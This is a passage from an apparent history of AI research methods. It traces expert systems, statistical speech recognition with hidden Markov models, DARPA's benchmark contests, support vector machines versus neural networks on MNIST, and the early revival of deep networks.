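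Members of the MYCIN team had early doubts about the method's main selling point, that each rule could stand alone. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules in 1976, often had trouble deciding which certainty factor to assign. In emails from that February, Clancey doubted that anyone could weigh a small piece of evidence without considering everything else about the patient. Jan Aikins, another member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without making the system worse.

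XCON shows what happened when a system kept growing. The early counts come from Polit, and the last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980 | about 750 |
| about 1981 | about 1,000 |
| about 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of XCON's rules changed every year because Digital kept changing its products. At its 1987 size, that meant about 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week, and a change to one rule could affect when others applied. XCON still performed well, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language, RIME. Polit had already judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. In Arthur's terms, returns increased with the number of users, since a popular shell attracted more tools and trained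 people. Within a single large system, however, each new rule made the next change harder.

Only a few expert systems had thousands of rules, according to Software Memories. Brittleness was a more common problem than size. Programs tended to fail badly just outside the cases their authors had foreseen. John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, gave the example of a patient with cholera, for whom MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without other treatment the patient would probably die of the diarrhoea first. MYCIN had no rule about this danger and no general knowledge of the body from which to infer it.

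### The fall in funding and the survival of rule engines

The market for Lisp machines failed first, and its rapid collapse removed one of the things that had kept expert systems dominant. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp well at a much lower price, and software companies were rewriting their tools in more common languages. Customers wanted this anyway, because an expert system was of limited use without access to the company's data. The encyclopedia article *Expert system* ranks integration, access to large databases and speed as problems at least as serious as knowledge acquisition.

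Government funding also shrank. According to Work, DARPA's support for university AI research had begun to fall even while companies were adopting expert systems. Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of the agency's computing office in 1987, made deep cuts in AI, and DARPA later made much of the remaining funding depend on results in scored contests. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. It had produced working parallel computers, but few people outside the project wanted them, and it had fallen far short of its goals for language.

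Yet the people who used expert systems were fairly content. *The Expert System Market in 1989 and in 1990* (1990), from the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, reported that the market was in its best shape for three years and that users had grown steadily more confident. The newsletter depended on the industry and so had an interest in good news, but its report also implies that the preceding years had been poor. Its account fits a market that had lost its expensive hardware but kept its customers.

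The decline went further among researchers, many of whom had reportedly begun to regard expert systems as something other than proper AI. In business, the AI label became a handicap, and companies in the 1990s often accepted tools from AI only under another name.

Expert system technology continued under other names, including "business rules." Neuron Data, one of the later expert system start-ups, became Blaze Software, and banks and insurers still use a descendant of its rule engine to decide on loans and claims. These rules usually come from laws and company policies that are already written down, so developers have much less need to get them from experts.

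## Speech recognition, hidden Markov models and the rise of benchmarks

In the 1970s and early 1980s, most American researchers in linguistics and AI preferred to study language with rules rather than statistics. DARPA then organised scored tests in which a statistical speech recogniser beat a rule-based one, and rules stopped dominating the field. Scored tests spread to most of machine learning, where they later helped keep a different method dominant.

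### Pierce's attack on speech research

In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive, chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they know of the language and the subject, so a machine that could take general dictation would need a native speaker's knowledge of English. He also objected that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. The work, he wrote, had been "an experience, not an experiment". High scores did not impress him, because a recogniser that got 95 percent of words right with a small vocabulary and a few speakers could do much worse under other conditions.

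In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, Liberman (2010) says the letter did even more damage than the translation report. Furui (2015) recalls in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech research for several years, until a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Some of the people who argued with Pierce were junior academics about to be denied tenure, and Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, says it wasn't a fair fight. Apart from one more attempt with symbolic methods between 1972 and 1975, the field received little American funding until 1986.

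IBM could ignore the letter. Jelinek joined the company in 1972 and worked on general dictation for the next decade or so, while most other American groups kept to small vocabularies or stayed out of the field. His group estimated probabilities from recorded speech and text, and compared algorithms by scoring them automatically on fixed data. Many linguists and AI researchers thought that counting words was a waste of time. Liberman remembers Church, then a student at MIT, quoting one of his AI professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell a grammatical but nonsensical sentence from the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred.

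### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

The statistical recognisers used hidden Markov models. The computer cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, starting a new one about every hundredth of a second, and summarises each slice's mix of frequencies in a few numbers. The model treats a word as a chain of states, with one or more states for each speech sound. At each new slice, it either stays in the same state or moves to the next, with fixed probabilities. Each state also has its own probabilities of producing different kinds of slice. The states are called hidden because the computer receives only the sound. Since the model can stay in a state for several slices, it can fit both fast and slow speakers.

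Suppose that a model of the word "see" has two states, S and E, and that a slice can only be a hiss or a hum. State S produces a hiss with probability 0.9, and state E produces one with probability 0.2 and a hum with probability 0.8. The model starts in S, moves to E with probability 0.5 at each new slice, and then stays there. The recording consists of a hiss, another hiss and a hum. The model can reach E in two ways:

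| States | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, E | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.162 |
| S, E, E | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.072 |

The probability of this sound given the word "see" is the sum of the two, 0.234. Training adjusts the model's probabilities to make the training recordings as likely as possible given their transcripts.

The recogniser needs the reverse probability, that of the words given the sound. By Bayes' rule, this is P(sound given words) × P(words) / P(sound). P(sound) is the same whatever the words were, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the words that maximise P(sound given words) × P(words). It estimates P(words) by counting how often words follow one another in a large body of text. For example, a recording might have probability 0.03 given "grade A" and 0.02 given "grey day". If "grey day" is three times as common in the text, its product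 is twice as large, so the recogniser chooses it even though "grade A" fits the sound better.

These counts cover only a few words at a time, so they miss the link between a verb and a distant subject. Church accepts this point, which Chomsky had also made, but reports that attempts to capture the rarer long-distance links usually broke more cases than they fixed.

### The common task framework

By the mid-1980s DARPA considered speech recognition a risky investment. According to Koch and Peterson, programme manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed in 1985 that research groups compete for the money. DARPA would choose a task, and each group would build a system and run it on previously unseen recordings. The group with the most accurate system would get the grant, but every group would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security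 Agency, put the plan into practice. Liberman gives Wayne the credit, and traces part of DARPA's effort to Jelinek's wish to share the cost of dictionaries and text collections.

This arrangement of shared training data, a hidden test set and a single score became known as the common task framework, and later as benchmarking. It addressed Pierce's complaint because two groups that used the same data and score could learn something definite by comparing their results.

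In speech recognition, the score was the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken.

Suppose somebody says "please send the two ships back to port by noon", and the recogniser returns "please send the new ships back port by the noon". It has substituted "new" for "two", deleted "to" and inserted "the". That makes three errors in ten words, an error rate of 30 percent.

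The measure is crude, because an error in a ship's name counts no more than an error in "the", and writing "is not" for "isn't" counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion. The rate can also exceed 100 percent, because insertions are unlimited. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which chose the test sentences and supplied the scoring program, recorded typical figures in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. The best results of October 1987 had a total error rate of 6.5 percent (2.5 percent substitutions, 1.5 percent deletions and 2.5 percent insertions), and the worst had a rate of 154.5 percent.

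Much of that gap came from a grammar that listed which words could follow which. The test used a vocabulary of 991 words, and the grammar cut the choices for the next word to about 60 on average. BBN Technologies, a research company that took part, had an error rate of 7.5 percent with the grammar and 32.4 percent without it.

### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Koch and Peterson, who interviewed several of the people involved, report that Wayne staged the first contest in 1987 between a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from BBN. BBN's system won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined in 1988, and this time the hidden Markov model won easily.

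The official record shows that the first comparison was looser than this suggests. Pallett writes that in March 1987 BBN tested a system that had already learned from the voices of its four test speakers. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon tested its system, ANGEL, on different sentences from ten other people, taken from the part of the collection meant for recognisers that must handle unfamiliar voices. Recognising unfamiliar voices is harder, so a narrow lead for BBN proved little. BBN had also written the sentences for the recordings, and its project report lists specifying the test database among BBN's own tasks.

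The tests of June 1988 were fairer because they used the same 300 sentences from twelve speakers for both kinds of recogniser. By then Carnegie Mellon, the university on the losing side, had already begun to change its method and was also reporting results for SPHINX, a recogniser that used hidden Markov models.

The hidden Markov model dated from the 1960s but was outside the mainstream of academic linguistics. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss it as "dumb engineering". He thought this was largely because computers were too slow, and recordings too scarce, to estimate so many probabilities. IBM had also been developing statistical recognition for about 15 years at its own expense, so the contests tested a method that someone else had already paid to develop.

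They did, however, persuade people whom arguments had not. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore describes hearing Jelinek speak in 1984. Moore had trained in formal grammars and was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek regularly at DARPA meetings and conferences, and he gradually changed his mind, as did much of his field.

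### Benchmarks spread and rules disappear

Researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel like schoolchildren. But the framework made it easier for newcomers to join by giving them a clear task and data. It also gave DARPA a record of steady improvement to use in defending its budget, even when there was no widely used product. Liberman argues that this allowed many small improvements to build up over decades until speech recognition and machine translation became usable without any major breakthrough.

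DARPA extended the framework to text retrieval, summarisation, translation and other language tasks. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 to provide shared data. Computer vision followed in 1993, when researchers at Bell Laboratories introduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous datasets in machine learning. Conferences began to run contests without DARPA, and companies began to sponsor them. Koch and Peterson report that a top score eventually replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for getting a paper into a leading conference, though it was not always enough.

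Church had by now become one of the leaders of the statistical revival. He dates its start in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, to 1988. Church and Liberman (2021) report in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that statistical papers were rare at the field's main conference in 1990, and that ten years later papers without statistics were rare. Church and his allies had only wanted "a seat at the table", and in 1993 they started a small workshop for work with large collections of text. By 2011 he thought they had been too successful and had left little room for anything else. Students no longer learned Chomsky's and Pierce's objections, so they would not know where the popular methods were likely to fail.

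Benchmarks only partly explain this swing. Church also points to the funding shortage after 1987, which made people receptive to modest but reliable results. Another reason he gives is the growth of digital text. A collection of one million words had once seemed large, but by the early 1990s some laboratories had hundreds of millions. Statistical methods could use the extra text, whereas people still had to write the rules for rule-based systems.

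Church describes the longer history as a pendulum that swings between rules and statistics about every 20 years, a cycle similar to the one in Poggio's flu analogy. He admits that he drew the curve to make a point and did not fit it to data. The curve predicted a return to rules in the 2010s, but the field turned to neural networks instead.

### Why a new approach usually scores worse at first

Some speech researchers thought the contests had begun to hold back speech recognition. The best-known statement of this view is *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan, 1996). Bourlard (1995) had made the argument a year earlier in a conference paper with the same title. Engineers had spent years adjusting each part of the leading recognisers to suit the others. Almost any sufficiently new idea would upset these adjustments and raise the error rate, even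 if it could do better after similar work. A field that accepts only lower error rates will therefore reject such ideas. Bourlard described cases in which error rates had risen, in one case to 130 percent, before recognition eventually improved.

Suppose the leading system has a 10 percent error rate, while a new design starts at 15 percent and would reach 7 percent after three years of adjustment. If researchers drop whatever loses the yearly contest, they will drop the new design after its first year. Technology B in Arthur's second model fails for the same reason.

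*Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005), a later article that Bourlard and Hermansky co-wrote, shows the mechanism most clearly. Standard recognisers described sound in slices of 20 to 30 milliseconds. The group thought these slices were too short, since people are also poor at identifying speech sounds from very brief segments, and tried half-second windows instead. But a hidden Markov model treats each slice as independent evidence about the current state. Two half-second windows that start a hundredth of a second apart share 98 percent of their sound, so the model counts almost the same evidence repeatedly. The short slices and the hidden Markov model had "co-evolved", so a new description of sound was at a disadvantage in any test that used the old model.

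On a small task, recognising spoken numbers, one of the group's new descriptions had an error rate of 5.3 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for the standard one. The group got better results by adding long-window information to the standard description, which reduced the error rate from 20.3 to 18.3 percent in a 2004 test on telephone conversations. DARPA had paid for the work through the "Novel Approaches" part of its speech programme, so the agency that ran the contests also supported research that was unlikely to win them on its own.

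The weakness of Bourlard's argument is that it can excuse any method that scores badly. Most new ideas that raise the error rate are worse than existing methods, and the error rate alone cannot distinguish them from ideas that need more development. Morgan and colleagues partly solved this problem by showing that their new information improved a range of recognisers, trained on between 23 and 2,000 hours of speech. This was evidence that the information was useful, even though it could not yet replace the old description. In a reply to the 1996 article, Jelinek accepted that recognisers should use what is known about hearing, writing that aeroplanes do not flap their wings but have wings nevertheless.

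### Deep networks take over the acoustic model

Bourlard and Morgan had a stake in this argument, because they had spent years putting neural networks into speech recognisers based on hidden Markov models. The usual recogniser used fairly simple statistical curves to estimate how probable a slice was in each state. A neural network can do the same job indirectly. It takes several slices as input and estimates the probability of each state, which the computer then divides by how common that state is in general. If the network gives a state a probability of 0.6 and the state accounts for 0.1 of all speech, the result is 6. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the sound given the state, which is what the hidden Markov model needs. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, described a system of this kind for transcribing broadcast news.

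For years only a minority of researchers worked on such systems, partly because they took so long to train. The networks in the 2004 test had about eight million adjustable weights each and learned from about 360 million slices. The best results came when the network grew in proportion to the data, so twice as much speech required about four times as much training.

Between 2009 and 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google trained networks with many more layers, often on graphics processors, and used them in place of the statistical curves. The standard test for conversational speech was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on suggested topics. Researchers found it very hard because callers spoke casually, with any words they liked, over many kinds of telephone. Before deep networks, Morgan and colleagues had error rates of 39.1 percent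 with 64 hours of training speech and 30.8 percent with 200 hours, and their long-window information reduced these rates by 7 to 10 percent of their value. Deep networks reduced errors much more, and the leading laboratories switched to them within a few years. In a later lecture at MIT, Hermansky described the classifier in a speech recogniser as "deep neural nets as usual".

This episode supports both sides of the argument about benchmarks. A shared test let researchers show quickly that deep networks, which had been unpopular for a decade, worked well. Church and Liberman think shared benchmarks helped, and report that colleagues privately attributed the slow acceptance of deep networks to the lack of any way to check whether the idea was good. But the test helped deep networks only once they could win on it. Until then, a few people had kept the work going with other funding, as IBM had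 done for the hidden Markov model. Deep networks also had the advantage, which many new methods lack, of replacing just one part of the recogniser. Researchers could keep their pronunciation dictionaries, their word counts and the hidden Markov model itself, so switching took little work.

### How benchmarks favoured the new winner

Once deep networks led the benchmarks, in speech and then in image recognition after the ImageNet contest of 2012, the same tests made them harder to challenge. Koch and Peterson argue that when a top score decides whether a paper matters, the safest course for a researcher is to make small improvements to the leading method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and large neural networks strengthened each other, because benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are hard to understand, which makes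 it difficult to judge them in any other way. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, complain that the pursuit of top scores crowds out collaboration with other disciplines.

In the 1980s and 1990s, many machine learning papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Koch and Peterson found that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. If one method reaches 90 percent with a thousand examples and another reaches 92 percent with a million, readers of a learning curve have reason to be interested in both, but a table of final accuracy ranks the second method higher.

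## Support vector machines and the unpopularity of neural networks around 2000

Shared benchmarks helped statistical methods displace hand-written rules, but they explain less about which statistical method researchers then preferred. Backpropagation had made neural networks popular again in the late 1980s. By 2000 many researchers had dropped them in favour of the support vector machine (SVM), although the best networks still had some of the lowest error rates on a leading benchmark. AT&T Bell Laboratories had strong teams for both methods, and the same people often tested the two, so records from the time allow an unusually fair comparison.

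### The widest margin

An SVM sorts examples into two classes. Like a single perceptron unit, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. If each example has two inputs, we can draw the examples as points on a page, and the classifier is a straight line between the classes. Many lines usually separate the classes, and Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first one it finds. Vladimir Vapnik's solution, from 1965, was to choose the line with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin.

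Suppose each example has only one input. Two negative examples have the values 1 and 2, and two positive ones have the values 6 and 7. The margin runs from 2 to 6, and the boundary is halfway between, at 4. The examples at 2 and 6 are the support vectors because they alone determine the boundary, so removing the examples at 1 and 7 would leave it at 4.

Let w be the list of weights, b the constant and w · x the dot product, the sum of each weight times its matching input. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can scale them to give the support vectors totals of exactly 1 and −1. The width of the margin is then 2 / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the margin is widest when ‖w‖ is smallest. In the example, w is 0.5 and b is −2. The support vector at 2 gets 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, the one at 6 gets 1, and the width of the margin is 2 / 0.5 = 4.

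In most real data the classes overlap, so no line separates them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, solved this by letting examples break the rule at a price. In the form most people now use, which appears in the blog post *MNIST error rates for SVM on projected data* (2013), the computer minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

while keeping yᵢ × (w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − zᵢ for every example i. Here yᵢ is the example's class, 1 or −1. The slack zᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the amount by which the example falls short of its own side of the margin, and C is the price of each unit of slack.

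Suppose a stray positive example is added at 3. If the boundary stays at 4, this example gets a total of −0.5 when it should get at least 1, so its slack is 1.5 and the whole sum is 0.125 + 1.5 × C. Separating every example would require a boundary at 2.5 and a weight of 2, which makes the sum 2. The wide margin is better when C is 0.5, because its sum is only 0.875, but the narrow margin is better when C is 10, because the wide margin's sum is then 15.125. The user sets C to decide how much a few odd examples should count.

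### The kernel trick

No straight line can compute exclusive or. One remedy is to give the classifier products of the inputs as well as the inputs. For two inputs, the products could be x₁², √2 × x₁x₂ and x₂². But the number of products grows quickly. For a small image of 256 pixels, Cortes and Vapnik counted about 33,000 features with products of two pixels and about a billion with products of four.

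In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik found a way to use these features without computing them. An SVM uses only the dot products between pairs of examples, and a simple function of the original inputs, called a kernel, gives the dot product in the larger space directly. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) expand to (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), whose dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring the dot product of the original pairs, 3 + 2 = 5, gives the same result. For products of four pixels, the computer multiplies 256 pairs of numbers, adds the results and raises the sum to the fourth power, without computing the billion features.

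An SVM with this kernel can learn exclusive or. If "off" is −1 and "on" is 1, the positive examples are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). All four are support vectors, each with an influence of ⅛. To classify an input, the SVM squares its dot product with each support vector, adds the squares for the positive examples, subtracts those for the negative ones and multiplies the result by ⅛. The input (1, −1) has dot products of 2 and −2 with the positive examples and 0 with both negative ones, so its total is (4 + 4) / 8 = 1. The same calculation gives −1 for (1, 1). For any input (x₁, x₂), the formula reduces to −x₁x₂. The user has to choose the kernel in advance, whereas a neural network with a hidden layer learns its own features.

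### One solution and a theory

The sum that an SVM minimises is convex, or shaped like a single bowl, so any method that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. Two laboratories that use the same data, kernel and value of C therefore get equally good solutions. A neural network starts from random weights, and training may settle on a poor set of them. Its builder must also choose the number of layers and units, the step size and when to stop training. People who had spent years adjusting these settings could replace most of them with a choice of kernel and a value for C.

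SVMs also came with a theory of generalisation, the ability to classify examples outside the training set. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had measured the flexibility of a family of classifiers by the largest number of points that it can split in every possible way. Straight lines on a page can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but can never split four points in every way, so their "VC dimension" is three. A very flexible family can fit almost any data, including random labels, so a good fit is weak evidence that it has learned anything. Vapnik proved that the error rate on new examples is at most the error rate in training plus a term that grows with the VC dimension and shrinks with the number of training examples. Requiring a wide margin reduces the flexibility, even in a space with a billion dimensions.

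Another of Vapnik's limits is easier to check. If an SVM separates its training examples perfectly, its expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This is because leaving out an example that is not a support vector does not move the boundary, so the SVM would still classify that example correctly, and only support vectors could be misclassified when left out.

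Cortes and Vapnik tried this on 7,300 digits from American envelopes, with one SVM for each digit from 0 to 9. With products of four pixels, each SVM had 165 support vectors on average, which gives a limit of about 2.3 percent. Across their experiments, the limit stayed below 3 percent and the actual error rate of each SVM stayed below 1.5 percent. Going from products of three pixels to products of seven multiplied the number of features by about ten billion but only changed the error rate of the ten SVMs combined from 4.4 to 4.3 percent. The limit strictly applies to averages over many training sets, and they used the number of support vectors from just one. Even so, theories in machine learning rarely came within a few percentage points of the actual error rate.

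Neural networks had nothing comparable. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 Bell Laboratories comparison by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, described a network with about 123,000 weights that learned from 60,000 digits and got only 1.6 percent of new ones wrong. They called the success of such large networks "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that it occurred because training begins with small weights, which make a network behave like a much simpler one. A researcher who wanted proofs had reason to be uneasy about this, even though the error rate was low.

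### Handwritten digits from 1995 to 2003

MNIST, the set of handwritten digits from Bell Laboratories, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *The MNIST Database*, by Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, explains that an earlier government collection had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, who wrote much less neatly. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two groups so that the training and test sets would be alike. LeCun worked mainly on neural networks, and Cortes and Burges on SVMs.

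LeCun's networks were convolutional. Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, such as five by five pixels. The network applies the same weights to every patch, so a detector for a vertical stroke works wherever the stroke appears. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes. Sharing weights also reduces the number of weights, and LeNet-1, the first of these networks, had only about 3,000.

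The SVM did very well at first. On the envelope digits, Cortes and Vapnik's best version had an error rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for LeNet-1 and 6.6 percent for the best ordinary network with one hidden layer. It also trained faster than LeNet-1. But LeNet-1 was several years old by then, and the much larger MNIST set gave its makers a reason to design bigger networks. In the 1995 comparison, which Cortes and Vapnik co-wrote, the SVM had an error rate of 1.1 percent on MNIST. LeNet-5 had 0.9 percent, and a combination of three copies of LeNet-4 had 0.7 percent. The costs differed far more than the error rates:

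| | LeNet-5 | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 20 days | 10 days |
| Time to recognise one digit | 0.04 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Memory | 0.24 megabytes | 11 megabytes |

Researchers then improved both methods by using the fact that a digit stays the same if it moves or bends slightly. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reduced LeNet-5's error rate from 0.95 to 0.8 percent by adding distorted copies of the training digits. An SVM is slow to train on so many examples, because training may require comparing every pair. In *Improving the accuracy and speed of support vector learning machines*, Burges and Schölkopf avoided this problem by training an SVM once, shifting only its support vectors and training again on the result, which reduced the error rate from 1.4 to 1 percent. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) extended this method in *Training invariant support vector machines*, using 13 versions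 of each support vector, shifted by up to two pixels, and reached 0.56 percent, a record at the time.

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt soon broke the record. Their 2003 paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, reported an error rate of 0.4 percent with a fairly simple convolutional network. They distorted the digits by giving every pixel a random displacement and smoothing the displacements, so that each digit looked as if an unsteady hand had written it. With simpler distortions, such as rotation and slant, the same network had an error rate of 0.6 percent.

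| Year | Best convolutional network (percent wrong) | Best SVM (percent wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2002 | no new result | 0.56 |
| 2003 | 0.4 | no new result |

Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, examined whether the last of these gaps, 14 digits out of 10,000, was real. In repeated random samples of the test digits, the network beat DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM 96 percent of the time. But he also listed an SVM from Hitachi, with extra preprocessing of the images, that equalled the network. He concluded that handling distortion well mattered more than the choice of classifier, and that the network's only advantage, a slight one, was that it could train on new distortions at every pass, about a thousand in total for each original digit. An SVM trained on the same distortions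 would have to handle 60 million examples, and a million times as many pairs of examples as in the original set.

Keysers also warned that MNIST has no separate validation set, so some groups may have tuned their methods on the test images. Simard and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 10,000 training images for tuning.

On digit recognition, convolutional networks were the most accurate method in 1995, fell behind SVMs for about a year in 2002 and then retook the lead. But few people could build them, and ordinary networks had no such advantage. When trained without distorted copies of the images, the ordinary network of Simard and colleagues had an error rate of 1.6 percent, against 1.4 percent for a standard SVM. An SVM ignores the layout of an image and would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. This is a weakness with images, but many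 datasets are lists of measurements that have no layout. With a few thousand examples of this kind, an SVM was probably as accurate as a network and much less trouble to use.

### The NIPS remark

Simard and colleagues wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in the five years before their article. The field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), was named after these networks. In 2000, they wrote, its organisers pointed out that "the term 'neural networks' in the submission title was negatively correlated with acceptance". SVMs, Bayesian networks and variational methods (ways of approximating large probability calculations) were positively correlated with acceptance.

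This remark does not prove prejudice, though people often cite it as proof. Simard and his colleagues were repeating what the organisers had said, and they gave no figures. The correlation might also have arisen because the strongest researchers had already moved to other methods, leaving weaker papers on neural networks. The remark does show that an author in 2000 had a practical reason to avoid the term "neural networks". John Platt, a co-author, had invented one of the most widely used ways of training SVMs, so the group were not simply partisans of neural networks.

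In "Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis" (2003), Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt blamed the declining popularity of neural networks on a belief that training one took "arcane black magic". They left out most of the usual refinements and still set a record on the MNIST handwritten digits. Some of those refinements, they suggested, had been necessary only because computers were slow, and hardware had become about thirty times faster in eight years. They also thought engineers had avoided convolutional networks because such networks were complicated to program. Both explanations concern the effort of learning to use a method, which is a switching cost.

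### What kept SVMs popular, and their rivals

Small datasets favoured SVMs. Most researchers had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which an ordinary computer could compare in pairs but which were too few for a large network to perform at its best. LeCun and his co-authors, Vapnik among them, had predicted in 1995 that the networks' "advantage will become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". The evidence in favour of networks was therefore public, which partly meets Liebowitz and Margolis's condition that people knew of a better option. But in 1995 nobody knew how soon such large databases would exist outside a few tasks, and until they did, choosing an SVM was not a mistake.

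Software made SVMs easy to adopt. The University of Bristol's *List of References*, a bibliography of the field up to about 2000, lists a downloadable program from Royal Holloway, University of London, and fast training methods by Platt and Thorsten Joachims. LIBSVM, a free package from National Taiwan University, followed soon after. The bibliography also records how quickly SVMs spread to face detection, pedestrian detection, text sorting and the analysis of gene activity. Someone with an unusual kind of data could design a kernel for it and leave the rest of the software unchanged, so work on one problem helped with others, which is the increasing return to adoption in Arthur's model.

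The theorems also helped support vector machines, because a reviewer can check a proof more easily than a claim that somebody tuned a network skilfully. Peer review probably strengthened the preference over time, as people who had published on margins and kernels became reviewers. There is little evidence for this beyond the NIPS remark.

SVMs never dominated machine learning the way symbolic AI had dominated American AI funding. Bayesian networks (also called belief networks) remained strong wherever people wanted to reason about causes or missing information. Boosting, another rival, combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by training each with more emphasis on the errors of those before it. In the 1995 comparison, the second copy of LeNet-4 learned from a set of digits, half of which the first had misclassified, and the third learned from digits that the first two classified differently.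 A network that misclassifies 1 percent of 60,000 digits yields only 600 errors, enough for a training set of 1,200, so the team had to create more digits by distorting existing ones. Later versions of boosting mostly combined very simple rules or small decision trees.

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001. A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees, each from a random sample of the examples, and considers only a random subset of the possible questions at each branch. It combines the trees' predictions by vote, and because the trees make different errors, many of the errors cancel out. Random forests needed even less tuning than SVMs and did well on tables of mixed data. Around 2000, neural networks were losing researchers to several good alternatives, including SVMs and random forests.

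### The minority that stayed

Most accounts of how neural networks survived come from the people who eventually won or from their funders. When Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, 2024) recalled that in 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others had successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he had belonged to the institute's first programme, on AI and robotics, which began in 1983, so he was asking people who already knew him. LeCun also joined the new programme, along with neuroscientists, biologists, physicists and psychologists. The proposal was to find out how the brain learns to see and to build machines that learn in a similar way, which didn't depend on beating SVMs on a benchmark.

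Hinton has recalled that the approach he and LeCun were pushing was unpopular at the time, and that the CIFAR programme brought the leading neural network researchers together. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* credits CIFAR with taking a risk. A research method has no owner to support it, and CIFAR filled that role. It is harder to determine how much difference this made, because the programme's best-known members already had university posts and would probably have continued anyway. We also lack a comparable history of programmes that supported other unpopular methods without success, because nobody celebrates those.

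Neural networks had lost much of their standing at one influential conference, but they had not disappeared from industry. Banks were using convolutional networks to read cheques in the late 1990s, Microsoft employed Simard and his co-authors, and Bourlard and Morgan's circle kept networks in use in speech recognition. A popular history quoted on downes.ca exaggerates when it describes a few unyielding researchers surviving "dark decades of banishment".

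### Layer-by-layer training and a new name

Networks with many layers were still hard to train. As backpropagation passes the error signal back through each layer, it multiplies the signal by the slope of each unit's activation curve. The slope of the usual S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25, so after five layers the slopes alone reduce the signal to less than a thousandth of its original size. Unless large weights make up for this, the first layers learn very slowly.

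In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way round the problem. They trained the first layer on its own, without labels, to find features from which it could roughly reproduce the images. The outputs of that layer became the training data for the second layer, and so on upwards. They adjusted the whole network together only at the end, when each layer already had useful weights. Most of the learning needed no labelled examples.

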